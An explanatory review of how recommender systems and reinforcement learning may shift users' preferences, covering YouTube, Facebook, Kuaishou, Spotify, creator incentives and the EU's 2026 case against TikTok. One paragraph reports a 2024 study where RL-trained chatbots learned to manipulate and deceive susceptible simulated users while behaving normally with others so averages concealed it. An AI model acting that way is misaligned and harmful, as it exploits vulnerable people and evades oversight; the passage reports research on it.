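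In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern (2022) assume that people's preferences move towards items they like and away from items they dislike. Under this assumption, a recommender could get excellent ratings by picking almost anything a user mildly likes and showing it repeatedly. For example, if a user's liking for an item starts at 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the strength of each update in the model is also 0.1, the paper's equations give a liking of 0.74 after 25 showings and more than 0.99 after 50. Dean and Morgenstern therefore ask how to recommend things people enjoy without changing their preferences much, and show that a sufficiently varied catalogue makes this possible.

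These models make different assumptions about how people respond to the same post. An article from the other side makes partisans more extreme in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, but pulls anyone who clicks on it towards that side in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's. A feed full of opposing views would therefore polarise the first population and moderate the second. The models can show what follows from an assumption about people, but not whether the assumption is true. They also mostly leave out the people who post, who adapt to the ranker too.

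The simulated users in all of this work amount to a few numbers each, but experiments with chatbots have used richer ones. In 2024 a team led by Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll used RL to train language models to get positive feedback from users played by other language models. The chatbots reliably learned to manipulate and deceive susceptible users. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else, so an average over all users would barely show the manipulation. The users were still simulated, but nobody had programmed the manipulative tactics or the choice of targets.

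### Reinforcement learning at Facebook

By 2018 Facebook was already using RL to decide which notifications to send to people's phones, as Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) describe in *Horizon*. The older system predicted how likely a person was to click on a notification, or to have a meaningful interaction because of it, and combined these predictions in a weighted sum like the one that ranks the feed. That score missed any benefit that appeared long after the notification or that Facebook could not trace back to it.

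For each possible notification, the new system estimates the total future reward if Facebook sends it, Q(send), and if Facebook does not, Q(drop). The system sends the notification if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by a large enough margin. The reward counts the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification, which limits how many the system sends.

In a live test, the new system performed about as well as the old one at first, then did better as it retrained each day on data from the people receiving its notifications. The paper reports "a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions" but gives no percentage. A second system, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data and improved daily, weekly and monthly measures of activity without making the notifications less relevant.

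Facebook also built a tool to check whether a problem suits RL. Among other things, it looks for a feature of the recorded state that predicts reward and that the system's actions can change. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that if nothing recorded about the user helps predict the next state, RL has no advantage over ordinary prediction. So RL is useful in roughly the conditions that Kasirzadeh and Evans worry about, where an action can change the user in a way that increases later reward.

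The change may be harmless. A notification that a friend has replied might bring back someone who is glad to know, or it might help form a habit of checking the phone, and both would count as activity. In either case, the system decides when to interrupt people, not which political views to show them, so it is weak evidence for what Russell described.

### Reinforcement learning at YouTube

YouTube's published tests concern the recommendations themselves. In 2019, a Google team led by Minmin Chen described a system that chose candidates from millions of videos. Its reward covered the next four to ten hours of a user's activity. In live tests, it increased viewing time by less than 1%.

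Such systems learn mainly from records of what an earlier recommender did, which makes planning far ahead difficult. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026), which builds on Chen's work, gives the standard correction. It multiplies the weight of each recorded sequence by the ratio

probability that the new system makes this choice ÷ probability that the old system made it

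for every choice in the sequence. If the new system is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the sequence counts 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much. A few unusual sessions can then dominate what the system learns, and the problem gets worse as the sequences get longer. A slow campaign to change someone's politics would be very hard to learn this way.

In the same year, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested a planning system on YouTube's homepage in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*. They wrote that practical recommenders, including YouTube's own ranker, still focused largely on the user's immediate response. If so, few of the feeds in use when Russell's book came out planned ahead in the way the argument needs.

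The team kept the rest of the homepage ranker and replaced one part of it. Instead of predicted immediate engagement, the new version used a prediction of cumulative engagement over later visits. Visits can be minutes or days apart, so the system discounted by time. A reward at time t₂ counted for

γ^((t₂ − t₁)/c)

as much as the same reward at time t₁, where c sets the timescale. The team gave a small share of users the new system for three weeks, and their sessions had more engagement than those in the control group. The paper shows the gain only on a chart. It says that the system looked ahead by at most "N days" but does not say what N was, and it does not give γ or c either.

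A horizon of hours or days makes Russell's scenario less likely, since radicalisation would presumably take months, but does not rule it out. A planning system's behaviour depends on how many choices fit within the horizon. In the example above, planning began to favour item S at four showings, and someone scrolling through short videos can see four in a minute or two. A small change in taste that gains more engagement than it loses within a day could also happen again the next day, and these changes could add up without any long-term plan.

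### Radicalisation on YouTube

Outsiders can't see which of YouTube's rankers plan ahead, but they have studied whether its recommendations lead people to extreme content. A team led by Manoel Horta Ribeiro published one of the first large audits in 2020, using 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. Many of the people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. This fits the idea of a path to extremism, but comments don't show how people found the channels, and we would expect many extremists to have watched something milder anyway.

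Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used browsing records to analyse what 309,813 Americans watched on YouTube between 2016 and 2019. They found no evidence that recommendations were systematically causing people to watch far-right videos. What people watched mostly matched their interests on the rest of the web, so those interests may be another explanation for their viewing.

Annie Chen and colleagues combined browser data and surveys from 1,181 Americans in 2020. They found that 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist YouTube channels. These viewers tended to already have high levels of racial and gender resentment, and many reached the videos through subscriptions or links from other sites. People who did not subscribe to such channels rarely saw recommendations for them.

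Evidence from automated accounts is somewhat less reassuring. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues trained 100,000 of them on videos of a particular political leaning, then followed YouTube's recommendations. They reported in 2023 that YouTube tended to recommend videos that matched the account's politics, increasingly so for right-leaning accounts as they watched more. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme. The share from channels that promote conspiracy theories or similar material grew but never exceeded 2.5%, but more than 36% of the accounts were recommended at least one such video.

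These accounts can't show what a real person would have watched without the recommender. In 2024, Hosseinmardi's team tried to estimate this by giving bots the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then kept watching what the real user had watched, while others used simple rules to choose from YouTube's recommendations. The bots that relied only on recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users, and the difference was largest for the heaviest partisans. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while those on the homepage took longer.

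This is good evidence that YouTube was not driving the average partisan to extremes in that period. It is also hard to reconcile with a recommender that selects videos to keep people partisan because partisans click more. But YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to recommend borderline content less often, so the finding is weak evidence about earlier years. The bots also have no opinions that could change, so they cannot show whether recommendations change people's opinions.

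In a 2025 study, Naijia Liu and colleagues directly tested whether recommendations change people's opinions. They built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They altered the recommendations to be politically balanced or slanted, with the slant increasing in some cases, and measured opinions on gun control or the minimum wage. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, the slant affected what people chose to watch but had little consistent effect on their opinions. The team argues that people who believe recommendations polarise users should now have to prove it.

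That is a fair response to the claim that a few slanted videos turn ordinary viewers into partisans, but it goes too far as a response to Russell, because the experiments were short and a preference shift could build up over months. They would also miss a recommender that strongly affected a few susceptible people, as the chatbots in the 2024 experiments did. The researchers chose the slant themselves, whereas a system that learned from its users would select whatever worked on each of them.

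### What a direct test would need

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if it sometimes makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Researchers can simulate that condition, but tampering is hard to detect on a real platform because the company can't stop its recommendations from affecting preferences.

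A company could still get fairly close by randomly assigning users to a planning recommender or a myopic one for several months, and surveying their interests and opinions before and after. It could then add a post-period like the one in Google's ads tests, showing both groups the same videos for a while to isolate any change in the people themselves. The videos would have to come from channels that neither group had seen, to separate new tastes from new knowledge.

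YouTube already had two such groups for three weeks in 2019, but the published results cover only engagement. Facebook's results for notifications also cover only behaviour, not changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The simulations give good reason to think that planning systems can have an incentive to do so, but it is still not publicly known whether any live recommender has acted on it.

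## Many learners at once: Kuaishou's recommender and the people who post

Simulations of preference shifts usually have one recommender that learns and users who respond to it. On a real platform, the people who post also learn. They watch how their posts perform and change what they make, which changes what the recommender can choose from. When several learners adapt at once, each faces an environment that the others keep changing. Computer scientists study this problem as multi-agent reinforcement learning.

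*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a recommender designed to build lasting relationships between viewers and the creators they watch. The team works for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video and live-streaming company, and tested the system on more than 20 million people.

### Learning from clicks, follows and gifts

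The system treats each pair of a viewer and a creator as a separate decision problem. Its state includes facts about both people, how much the viewer has watched this creator, how many gifts the viewer has sent and how long ago the two last interacted. A gift is a virtual item that a viewer pays for and sends to a live-streamer. The system then chooses a number a that moves the creator up or down the ranking:

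final score = ordinary ranking score × (c + wa)ᵇ

where c, w and b are constants that the engineers set. The reward counts four events, each worth 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Event | Share of training examples in which it happens |
|---|---|
| Click | 3% |
| "Effective" view (presumably one that lasts long enough) | 1% |
| Follow | 0.2% |
| Gift | 0.01% |

A separate neural network estimates the future total of each event, and the company can choose which estimates to use. The team used follows and gifts for live streams, and watch time for short videos.

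Gifts are too rare to learn from easily, so the networks share their first layer. The system then uses what it learns from plentiful clicks and views to help predict who will later follow or pay. Another network predicts whether the viewer will send a gift in the current interaction.

Delay is a harder problem, because reinforcement learning requires a record of the state that followed each action, and here the next state can be observed only when the viewer encounters the creator again, perhaps weeks later. Kuaishou also stores a limited history for each viewer. The team could match only 47% of interactions with the same pair's previous one, so it trained a model to predict the next state and used the predictions in place of the missing records.

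That model learned from pairs whose earlier interactions were still on file, who are probably the ones who interact most often. Its predictions may be worse for people who have just discovered a creator, and those are the cases for which the system needs it most. Li and colleagues prove that errors in these predictions can distort the estimated future reward by at most

Lε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest prediction error, L measures how sharply the reward changes with the state, and γ is the discount factor. With their γ of 0.9, the limit is 100Lε. The discounted total for one type of event can never exceed 10, so the guarantee is empty once Lε reaches 0.1. The live test is better evidence. Without the predicted states, the system raised revenue by 15%, compared with 39% for the full version, although the margins of error overlap.

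### What rose in the live tests

The revenue test ran from July to October 2024 on the live-stream feed of Kwai, an app with over 100 million users and a million creators. The new system ranked the feed for 20% of users.

| Outcome | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | +38.64% | 13.43% to 60.31% |
| New followers for creators | +8.28% | 0.91% to 14.38% |
| Pairs with a "deep" relationship | +5.85% | 1.34% to 8.93% |
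| People sending gifts each week | +5.37% | 0.11% to 8.71% |

Revenue rose far more than the number of people sending gifts. If all the revenue came from gifts, the average giver spent about 32% more (1.3864 ÷ 1.0537 = 1.32). The extra money may have come from contented fans or from a few people who spent more than they could afford, and the recommender's reward would be the same in both cases. Li and colleagues do not report how the extra spending was distributed among givers.

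A second test, on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, found much smaller gains. Watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time on the app by 0.083% and weekly retention by 0.021%. Li and colleagues write that a retention gain of this size reflects millions of additional active users. That can't be right, because a platform would need nearly five billion users for 0.021% of them to be even one million people.

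They also report higher "user satisfaction", which they define as longer sessions, more watch time and a higher click rate, without having asked the users. The reward doesn't account for whether people enjoyed what they watched, slept less or regretted a payment, and it includes no penalty for an additional hour or gift. Facebook's notification system, by contrast, subtracted a penalty for each notification it sent.

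The tests could also miss changes in creators' behaviour. Kuaishou assigned viewers to groups, but the same creators performed for both groups. If the extra gifts led the creators to stream more often or ask for gifts more insistently, the control group would have seen that too.

### Why a better reward is hard to optimise

The obvious remedy is to put users' well-being into the reward, but platforms rarely observe it. Engineers often measure viewing instead, even when they are trying to improve on that measure. *MTRec* (2025) points out that a click doesn't mean a user was satisfied, then reports success as a 7% rise in viewing time. *RecoMind* (2025) tested a system for "in-session user satisfaction" on 40 million people. As evidence, it reports that they watched 8.85% more videos, watched 15.81% more videos for at least ten seconds and saved 3.69% more.

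The rarity of answers about well-being is, by itself, a weak reason not to learn from them, because Kuaishou learns from gifts, which follow about one interaction in 10,000. Someone who watches 120 videos a day would reach 10,000 interactions in about 12 weeks, so a platform that asked each user one question about well-being every 12 weeks could collect answers as often as Kuaishou collects gifts.

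A gift goes to a particular creator, however, while an answer about well-being reflects everything the person watched and everything else that happened to them. To learn from that answer, the system would have to divide the credit or blame among 10,000 videos. Kuaishou's method avoids this problem by considering each pair of viewer and creator without regard to what the viewer does with other creators. That may work for gifts, but it can't detect harm that comes from the combination of videos, such as lost sleep from watching good videos until 3 a.m.

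A company with several goals must also reduce them to one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a reward for advertisements on Pinterest that adds estimated revenue to estimated value for the user. The team also tried leaving out user value and weighting the two differently for different kinds of campaign. Any such sum sets an exchange rate between the goals. Suppose that an hour someone enjoys counts as +1 and an hour someone regrets counts as −3. The system will then accept one regretted hour in return for four enjoyed ones, even if they belong to different people, and data cannot show that 3 was the right number.

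Past data cause problems because they come from a different recommender. *NEXT* (2026) explains that the usual tests on past data give a system higher scores for repeating what people already engaged with, and lower scores for sensible suggestions that the old system never made. (Its own live test reports a 0.53% rise in watch time as "user satisfaction".) Past data can also mislead companies when they choose ranking weights. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates from past behaviour are precise but biased, because users and sessions differ in ways that nobody recorded. Experiments avoid this bias, but a company can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights.

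Kuaishou's results show how much a simulation built from past data can differ from a live feed. With simulated users, the new system produced 6.3 times as much watch time as an ordinary ranking model, but on the real short-video feed it increased watch time by only 0.131%. The real feed was probably much harder to improve than the simulated baseline, but a company that trusted the simulator would still have greatly overestimated the gain.

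Even with a perfect reward, the recommender would still have the problem that creators respond to whatever it favours. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites two studies of this on large video platforms. In one, creators whose videos received more exposure made considerably more of them, with no loss of quality. In the other, a field experiment, recommending popular videos increased viewing but could reduce the number of new videos people made.

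### A game between two creators

A small game shows how creators can make things worse for themselves and their audience without anyone intending it. Suppose two creators, A and B, cover the same subject, and each chooses between careful and provocative posts. The table gives the attention each receives, in thousands of hours a week.

| | B is careful | B is provocative |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 5, B 5 | A 3, B 7 |
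| A is provocative | A 7, B 3 | A 4, B 4 |

A gains 2 by turning provocative if B is careful, and 1 if B is provocative. A therefore does better with provocative posts whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both end up with 4 instead of 5, and total attention falls from 10 to 8. If only one creator goes back to careful posts, that creator drops to 3. Game theorists call an outcome where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice a Nash equilibrium.

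When the first creator switches, the total stays at 10, so a platform that monitors only total attention would notice no change until the second creator followed. But provocative posts would now be getting 7 and careful ones 3. If a recommender that learns from engagement responded by promoting provocative posts, it would strengthen the incentive to make them.

Two creators who compete every week might restrain each other. Suppose each stays careful until the other turns provocative, then turns provocative permanently. If next week's attention counts δ times as much as this week's, staying careful is worth 5 ÷ (1 − δ), while switching is worth 7 + 4δ ÷ (1 − δ). Neither creator gains by switching if δ is at least 2/3. But on a platform with a million creators, hardly anyone would notice one person switching, so the threat of retaliation would be a weak deterrent.

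The platform could instead reduce the reach of provocative posts. A penalty of 1.5 is too small to keep both creators careful, because the first to switch still gets 5.5 instead of 5. The second would then get 2.5 by switching and 3 by staying careful, so one creator ends up provocative and the other careful. A penalty above 2 keeps both careful, but only if the platform recognises every provocative post. If it catches only half, the penalty has to exceed 4, and a creator whose careful post is penalised by mistake loses more.

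With these numbers, provocation eventually hurts the platform's business. If both creators got 6 by being provocative, the platform would have no commercial reason to intervene, even though users might like the result no better. Publishers' complaints to Facebook after 2018 suggest that the incentive to switch is real, but they don't show which set of numbers is more realistic.

### When creators choose how much to post

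Yao and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, model creators who always cover the same subject at the same quality and choose only how often to post. Each user has a fixed amount of attention. If creator i makes xᵢ posts and the user values them at wᵢ, the creator's share of that attention is

xᵢe^(βwᵢ) ÷ Σ xₖe^(βwₖ)

where β sets how closely the recommender follows the user's tastes. At β = 0 it ignores them, and every post has the same chance. Creators weigh this share against the cost of making posts.

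Suppose one user values A's posts at 1 and B's at 0.5, and a post must bring its creator at least 5% of the user's attention to be worth making. The next table shows the equilibrium as the recommender becomes more selective.

| How much likelier a post by A is to appear than a post by B | Average value of what the user sees | Total posts made |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0.75 | 10 |
| 3 times | 0.875 | 7.5 |
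| 9 times | 0.95 | 3.6 |

Better matching gives the user more of what they like, but it also weakens both creators' reason to post, because A gets most of the attention anyway and B can't win much of it by working harder. Yao and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally when there is only one type of user and the recommender is already selective enough. In simulations with 1,000 users and 200 creators, some based on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, the same trade-off appeared with many types of user.

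They treat total output as a measure of the platform's long-term health, which is debatable, because ten posts are not obviously better than 3.6 if the user has time for only three. The best level of selectivity they found improved their overall score by more than 20% compared with almost exact matching. That score depends on another chosen weighting, which counts a unit of output as worth half a unit of user satisfaction.

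### When creators choose what to post

Creators can also change their subject or style. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, represent each user's tastes and each creator's style as a direction in space. After a recommendation, a user's direction u shifts towards

u + ηfv

where v is the creator's direction, η is the speed of change, and f is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. Creators likewise move towards the users who like their work and away from those who don't.

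Lin and colleagues prove that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and nobody changes too quickly, users and creators will end up in one cluster or two opposite ones from almost any starting point. The theorem gives no estimate of how long this takes. It still applies when the recommender adds variety by showing some items at random or by giving a bonus to items unlike those the user has recently seen, because both of these common methods leave every creator with some chance of reaching every user.

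Restricting each user to the closest few creators can prevent it. The table shows simulations with 100 users and 50 creators.

| Creators eligible for each user | Polarisation among creators (1 = complete) | Variety of items recommended to a user |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

With this remedy, many small bubbles replace two large camps. The platform as a whole becomes more varied, but each user sees almost no variety. The result also depends on people moving away from things they dislike. In 2020, Facebook users did not detectably do so when they saw more posts from the other political side.

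The two models have conflicting implications for exploration. In Yao and colleagues' model, less selective recommendations encourage creators to produce more, but in Lin and colleagues' model they give all creators the same audience, which tends to make their work more similar. Real creators decide both how much to post and what to post about, so neither result is enough to determine how much exploration a platform should use.

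Wang, Xu and Li (2025), in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare*, consider how a platform should estimate tastes from noisy data. Engineers often use regularisation, which shrinks uncertain estimates towards zero, making them steadier (lower variance) but systematically wrong (higher bias). Suppose a user values popular content at 0.8 and niche content at 0.6, and the platform has data on nine popular items and one niche item. With a regularisation strength of 1, and ignoring noise, the estimates are 0.8 × 9/10 = 0.72 and 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.30.

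With a fixed catalogue, this error does no harm, because the user prefers popular items and gets one. But when creators adapt, they make what the platform estimates the user wants, so bias in the estimate carries over into the content. The user wants popular and niche elements in a ratio of 4 to 3, but creators would supply them at 12 to 5. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that platforms with competing creators should use weaker regularisation.

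None of these results comes from a live test.

| Model | What the team proved | What the team simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Satisfaction and output conflict, for one type of user | The same conflict with many types of user |
| Lin and colleagues | Users and creators end in one or two clusters, for any number of each, under limits on how fast they change | The same outcome without those limits, and the effect of restricting eligible creators |
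| Wang and colleagues | Weaker regularisation is best, for one user who prefers popular content, when there are enough items | The same result with many users, using film ratings and Amazon video reviews |

The proofs hold within their assumptions, and the simulations show that some of those assumptions could be relaxed. But film ratings contain no information about how a creator would respond to a new ranking, so the simulations based on them still take the creators' behaviour from the model.

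### Asking users about single items

Platforms can collect better signals without a complete theory of creators, most directly by asking people about what they have just seen. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys in 2024. Only a few people answer, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered and adds the prediction to the ranking score. Surveys go to a random sample of users and items, whereas clicks and likes come disproportionately from the most active people.

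One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain only 4% of the variation. They can still be useful when there are many items to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, the item with the highest prediction out of 100 will score about 0.5 standard deviations (SD) above average on the real survey. Perfect predictions would find one about 2.5 SD above average.

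Facebook now uses a survey of this kind for Reels, its short videos. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), users choose one of five answers to rate how closely a video fits their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that the resulting model recommends more niche, high-quality videos and increases engagement, retention and satisfaction. Asking users is better than guessing from watch time, but a video can match someone's interests even when they have already watched too many that night.

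Quality signals rate an item regardless of who is watching. Google pays people to rate search results, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge or advice. Such signals can help a company keep its users. When Facebook tested removing some quality checks, it found that people were less active two years later. The checks for clickbait and for pages built mainly to show advertisements mattered most.

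In an interview for *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, said it is hard to convince colleagues that something that hurts their current metrics will help in two years. He said many therefore optimise for the short term. In the same interview, Jonathan Stray, who later helped run the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, estimated that only 1% or 2% of people use the controls that platforms give them over their feeds. Companies therefore can't rely on users to correct a bad default.

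Surveys and quality ratings both leave out effects that build up over many items. Creators will also learn what scores well, so a rating that tracks quality this year may be high next year for posts that only imitate it.

### Early signs of lasting interest at Spotify

A platform that cares about lasting interest doesn't have to wait for all the evidence. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, explain that it scored each show as

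chance that the user tries the show × expected days of listening in the next 60 if they do

A show with a 10% chance of being tried and two expected days of listening scores 0.2, while one with a 5% chance and eight expected days scores 0.4. The second show ranks higher even though fewer people will try it. But Spotify had to wait 60 days to learn anything about how long listeners would stay with a new show.

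Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the full 60-day records of older shows to recognise early patterns that tend to precede lasting interest. The model then updated its estimate for a new show daily. Ten days of data were enough for fairly accurate predictions. Checking only whether people returned the next day did poorly in simulations.

The live test ran for two months with hundreds of millions of users. Both groups' rankings were optimised for 60-day listening, but only the treatment group's ranking used the early signs.

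| Result per recommendation shown | New shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| People trying the show | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |

This is the best live evidence here that a platform can optimise for a longer-term outcome than a click. But the measure counts only listening that followed directly from a recommendation. Someone who takes up a new podcast may drop an old one, so a 7% gain doesn't mean people listened 7% more in total. Zhang and colleagues also assume that one user's recommendations don't affect another user. And the reward still counts listening the same way whether people value a podcast or play it out of habit.

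### Retention and a simulated addict

Retention seems to be a broader goal, since people can be expected to stop using a service that makes them miserable. An earlier system designed to improve retention, RLUR, kept users in Kuaishou's simulation watching about 2.5 times as long as the ordinary ranking model did. The simulation did not measure whether they came back in later weeks.

Pinterest has tested a more specific proxy on live users. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a ranker that predicts whether people will return to items they have saved. Returning to a saved recipe is better evidence of its value than glancing at it. Over two months in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on saved items during later visits rose by roughly 1%.

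The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok would look like satisfied customers in retention data, as would people who keep coming back out of compulsion.

Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*, simulate compulsive use directly. Their user can be in a healthy state, a neutral one, on the platform, or suffering the after-effects of too much use. The value the user places on each action is

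Q = βP + (1 − β)H

where P comes from planning ahead and H from habit. The recommender chooses among four kinds of content and receives a reward when the user accepts. Bolis and colleagues count a user as addicted if they fail to find the course of action that is best for them in the long run.

The recommender learned which content worked best and steered users towards addictive use. Users who relied more on planning were less likely to become addicted. But when the team hid from users that they could reach the healthy state, many more became addicted, even those who gave planning and habit equal weight. Knowing about a better alternative may therefore matter as much as self-control, at least in this simple model.

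The paper's subtitle refers to "addiction-aware" recommenders, but the team did not test one. The simulated recommender's reward includes no penalty for after-effects on the user. Adding one would be easy in the simulation, where the user's state is a known variable. A real platform would have to ask users about their state or infer it from the same behaviour that it now counts as success.

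## What companies must find out and what they knew: TikTok in the EU and Meta in US courts

To make its ranker serve users' well-being, a platform would first have to find out how its users were doing. EU law now requires the largest platforms to investigate the risks they create, including risks to mental health. Lawsuits in the United States have revealed some of what companies had already learned privately.

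### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, and its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compare what Meta and TikTok have told the EU with documents from American lawsuits. They list four kinds of "systemic risk" that the largest platforms must assess every year:

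- illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights
- risks to civic debate, elections and public security
- risks to public health and to minors, including physical and mental well-being

Article 34 of the Act requires a company to consider how the design of its recommender system affects these risks. The company must also assess them before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Article 35 requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) explains that the duty goes well beyond removing illegal content, so a company can break the law through design alone.

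The Act leaves the choice of method to the company. It doesn't require a randomised trial, a holdout or even a survey, so a company can describe a risk at length without measuring it. Chapman and Steinberg find that the reports from the first two years often did this, dealing mainly with content and users' behaviour and including no figures to show whether the safeguards worked. On elections and civic debate, Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* finds no substantive progress between the first set of reports and the second, published in November 2025. By contrast, an EU overview of these risks concluded that the platforms' measures were proving effective, according to Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms*.

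Article 40 is meant to let outsiders check on platforms. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and a wider group can collect publicly visible data. In October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, issued preliminary findings against TikTok over access to public data, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Even with full access, researchers would have no right under Article 40 to put a random half of TikTok's users on a different feed, and TikTok could not give them answers about people's mood if it has never asked.

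### How TikTok rated its own rabbit holes

A "rabbit hole" is a stream of recommendations that gets narrower, and sometimes more extreme, as a user responds to it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines how TikTok dealt with this risk in its 2025 report to the EU. TikTok calls the risk "Concentrated Content" and accepts that repeatedly watching similar videos may harm well-being even when every video follows TikTok's rules.

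TikTok rated this risk only as part of a category that also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category's severity medium-high and its probability "likely", which made the overall risk medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

The main safeguard is "dispersion", breaking up runs of similar videos on themes that could be harmful in quantity. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It supported the lower rating by citing its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so removals can't show whether dispersion works.

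TikTok could instead have reported how often one sad video follows another. Suppose, as a made-up example, that someone watches 400 videos in a day, 40 of them about sadness and all 40 within the rules. If the 40 are scattered at random, the chance that a sad video is followed by another is about 10%. If they come in one unbroken run, it is 97.5% (39 out of 40). Neither the number of removals (zero) nor the number of sad videos (40) differs between the two cases. A company could track this chance, and how it changes after someone lingers on a sad video, without asking users anything.

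Even that figure would describe only the feed, so TikTok would still need to find out whether people with the scattered feed felt any better than people with the unbroken run.

### The finding of 6 November 2026

The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. It has issued three sets of preliminary findings this year.

| Date | Subject | What the Commission objected to |
|---|---|---|
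| 6 February 2026 | Addictive design | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender, with too little assessment of the harm they could do |
| 24 July 2026 | Minors' accounts | Minors can make their accounts public, and TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user |
| 6 November 2026 | Rabbit holes | Repeated recommendation of similar videos, with inadequate assessment and ineffective safeguards |

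The February finding already covered the recommender as one of several features that keep people on the app, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). SCL's *European Commission says TikTok's addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents. The Journal reported that TikTok called the Commission's account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless". The July finding, summarised in the IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), concerned who can see what minors post.

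The November finding is about the ranking itself. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, TikTok's "For You" feed treats this as interest and recommends more of them. The Commission alleges two failures:

- **Assessment:** TikTok did not adequately examine how its algorithm may lead people into rabbit holes.
- **Mitigation:** TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. Dispersion leaves too much repetition, and the "not interested" button may not change the feed because the algorithm gives priority to viewing time.

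Officials added that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, according to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time to choose recommendations, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok replied that the findings were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how the platform works (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*).

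None of this is final. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and a board of national regulators will also give its view. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, depending on the breach's nature, gravity, recurrence and duration, according to IT-Online. The design changes TikTok will have to make are also undecided.

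### Evidence of harm or of poor assessment?

Martin reports that officials obtained TikTok's internal documents and data, studied roughly 20,000 videos, and consulted mental health professionals and specialists in system design. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including clips from trends such as "what I eat in a day". The officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm.

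Evidence like this can show how many weight-loss videos follow the first one and whether pressing "not interested" stops them. If the results hold up, they are good grounds for saying that TikTok's safeguards don't work. But to learn how the videos affect viewers, the Commission would have to compare people who saw different feeds, and it has not described any such comparison. A psychiatrist may be right that a run of such videos is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, but that expert judgement about risk is not an estimate of how many people are harmed.

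The European Commission says in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* that endless repetition "can be harmful" when it involves subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. An official told reporters more bluntly that long chains of similar videos have "a negative impact on people's mental well-being".

Because the law requires companies to assess and reduce risks, the Commission could find TikTok in breach even if no one could identify a user it had harmed. A final decision against TikTok therefore wouldn't establish that its feed makes Europeans more depressed.

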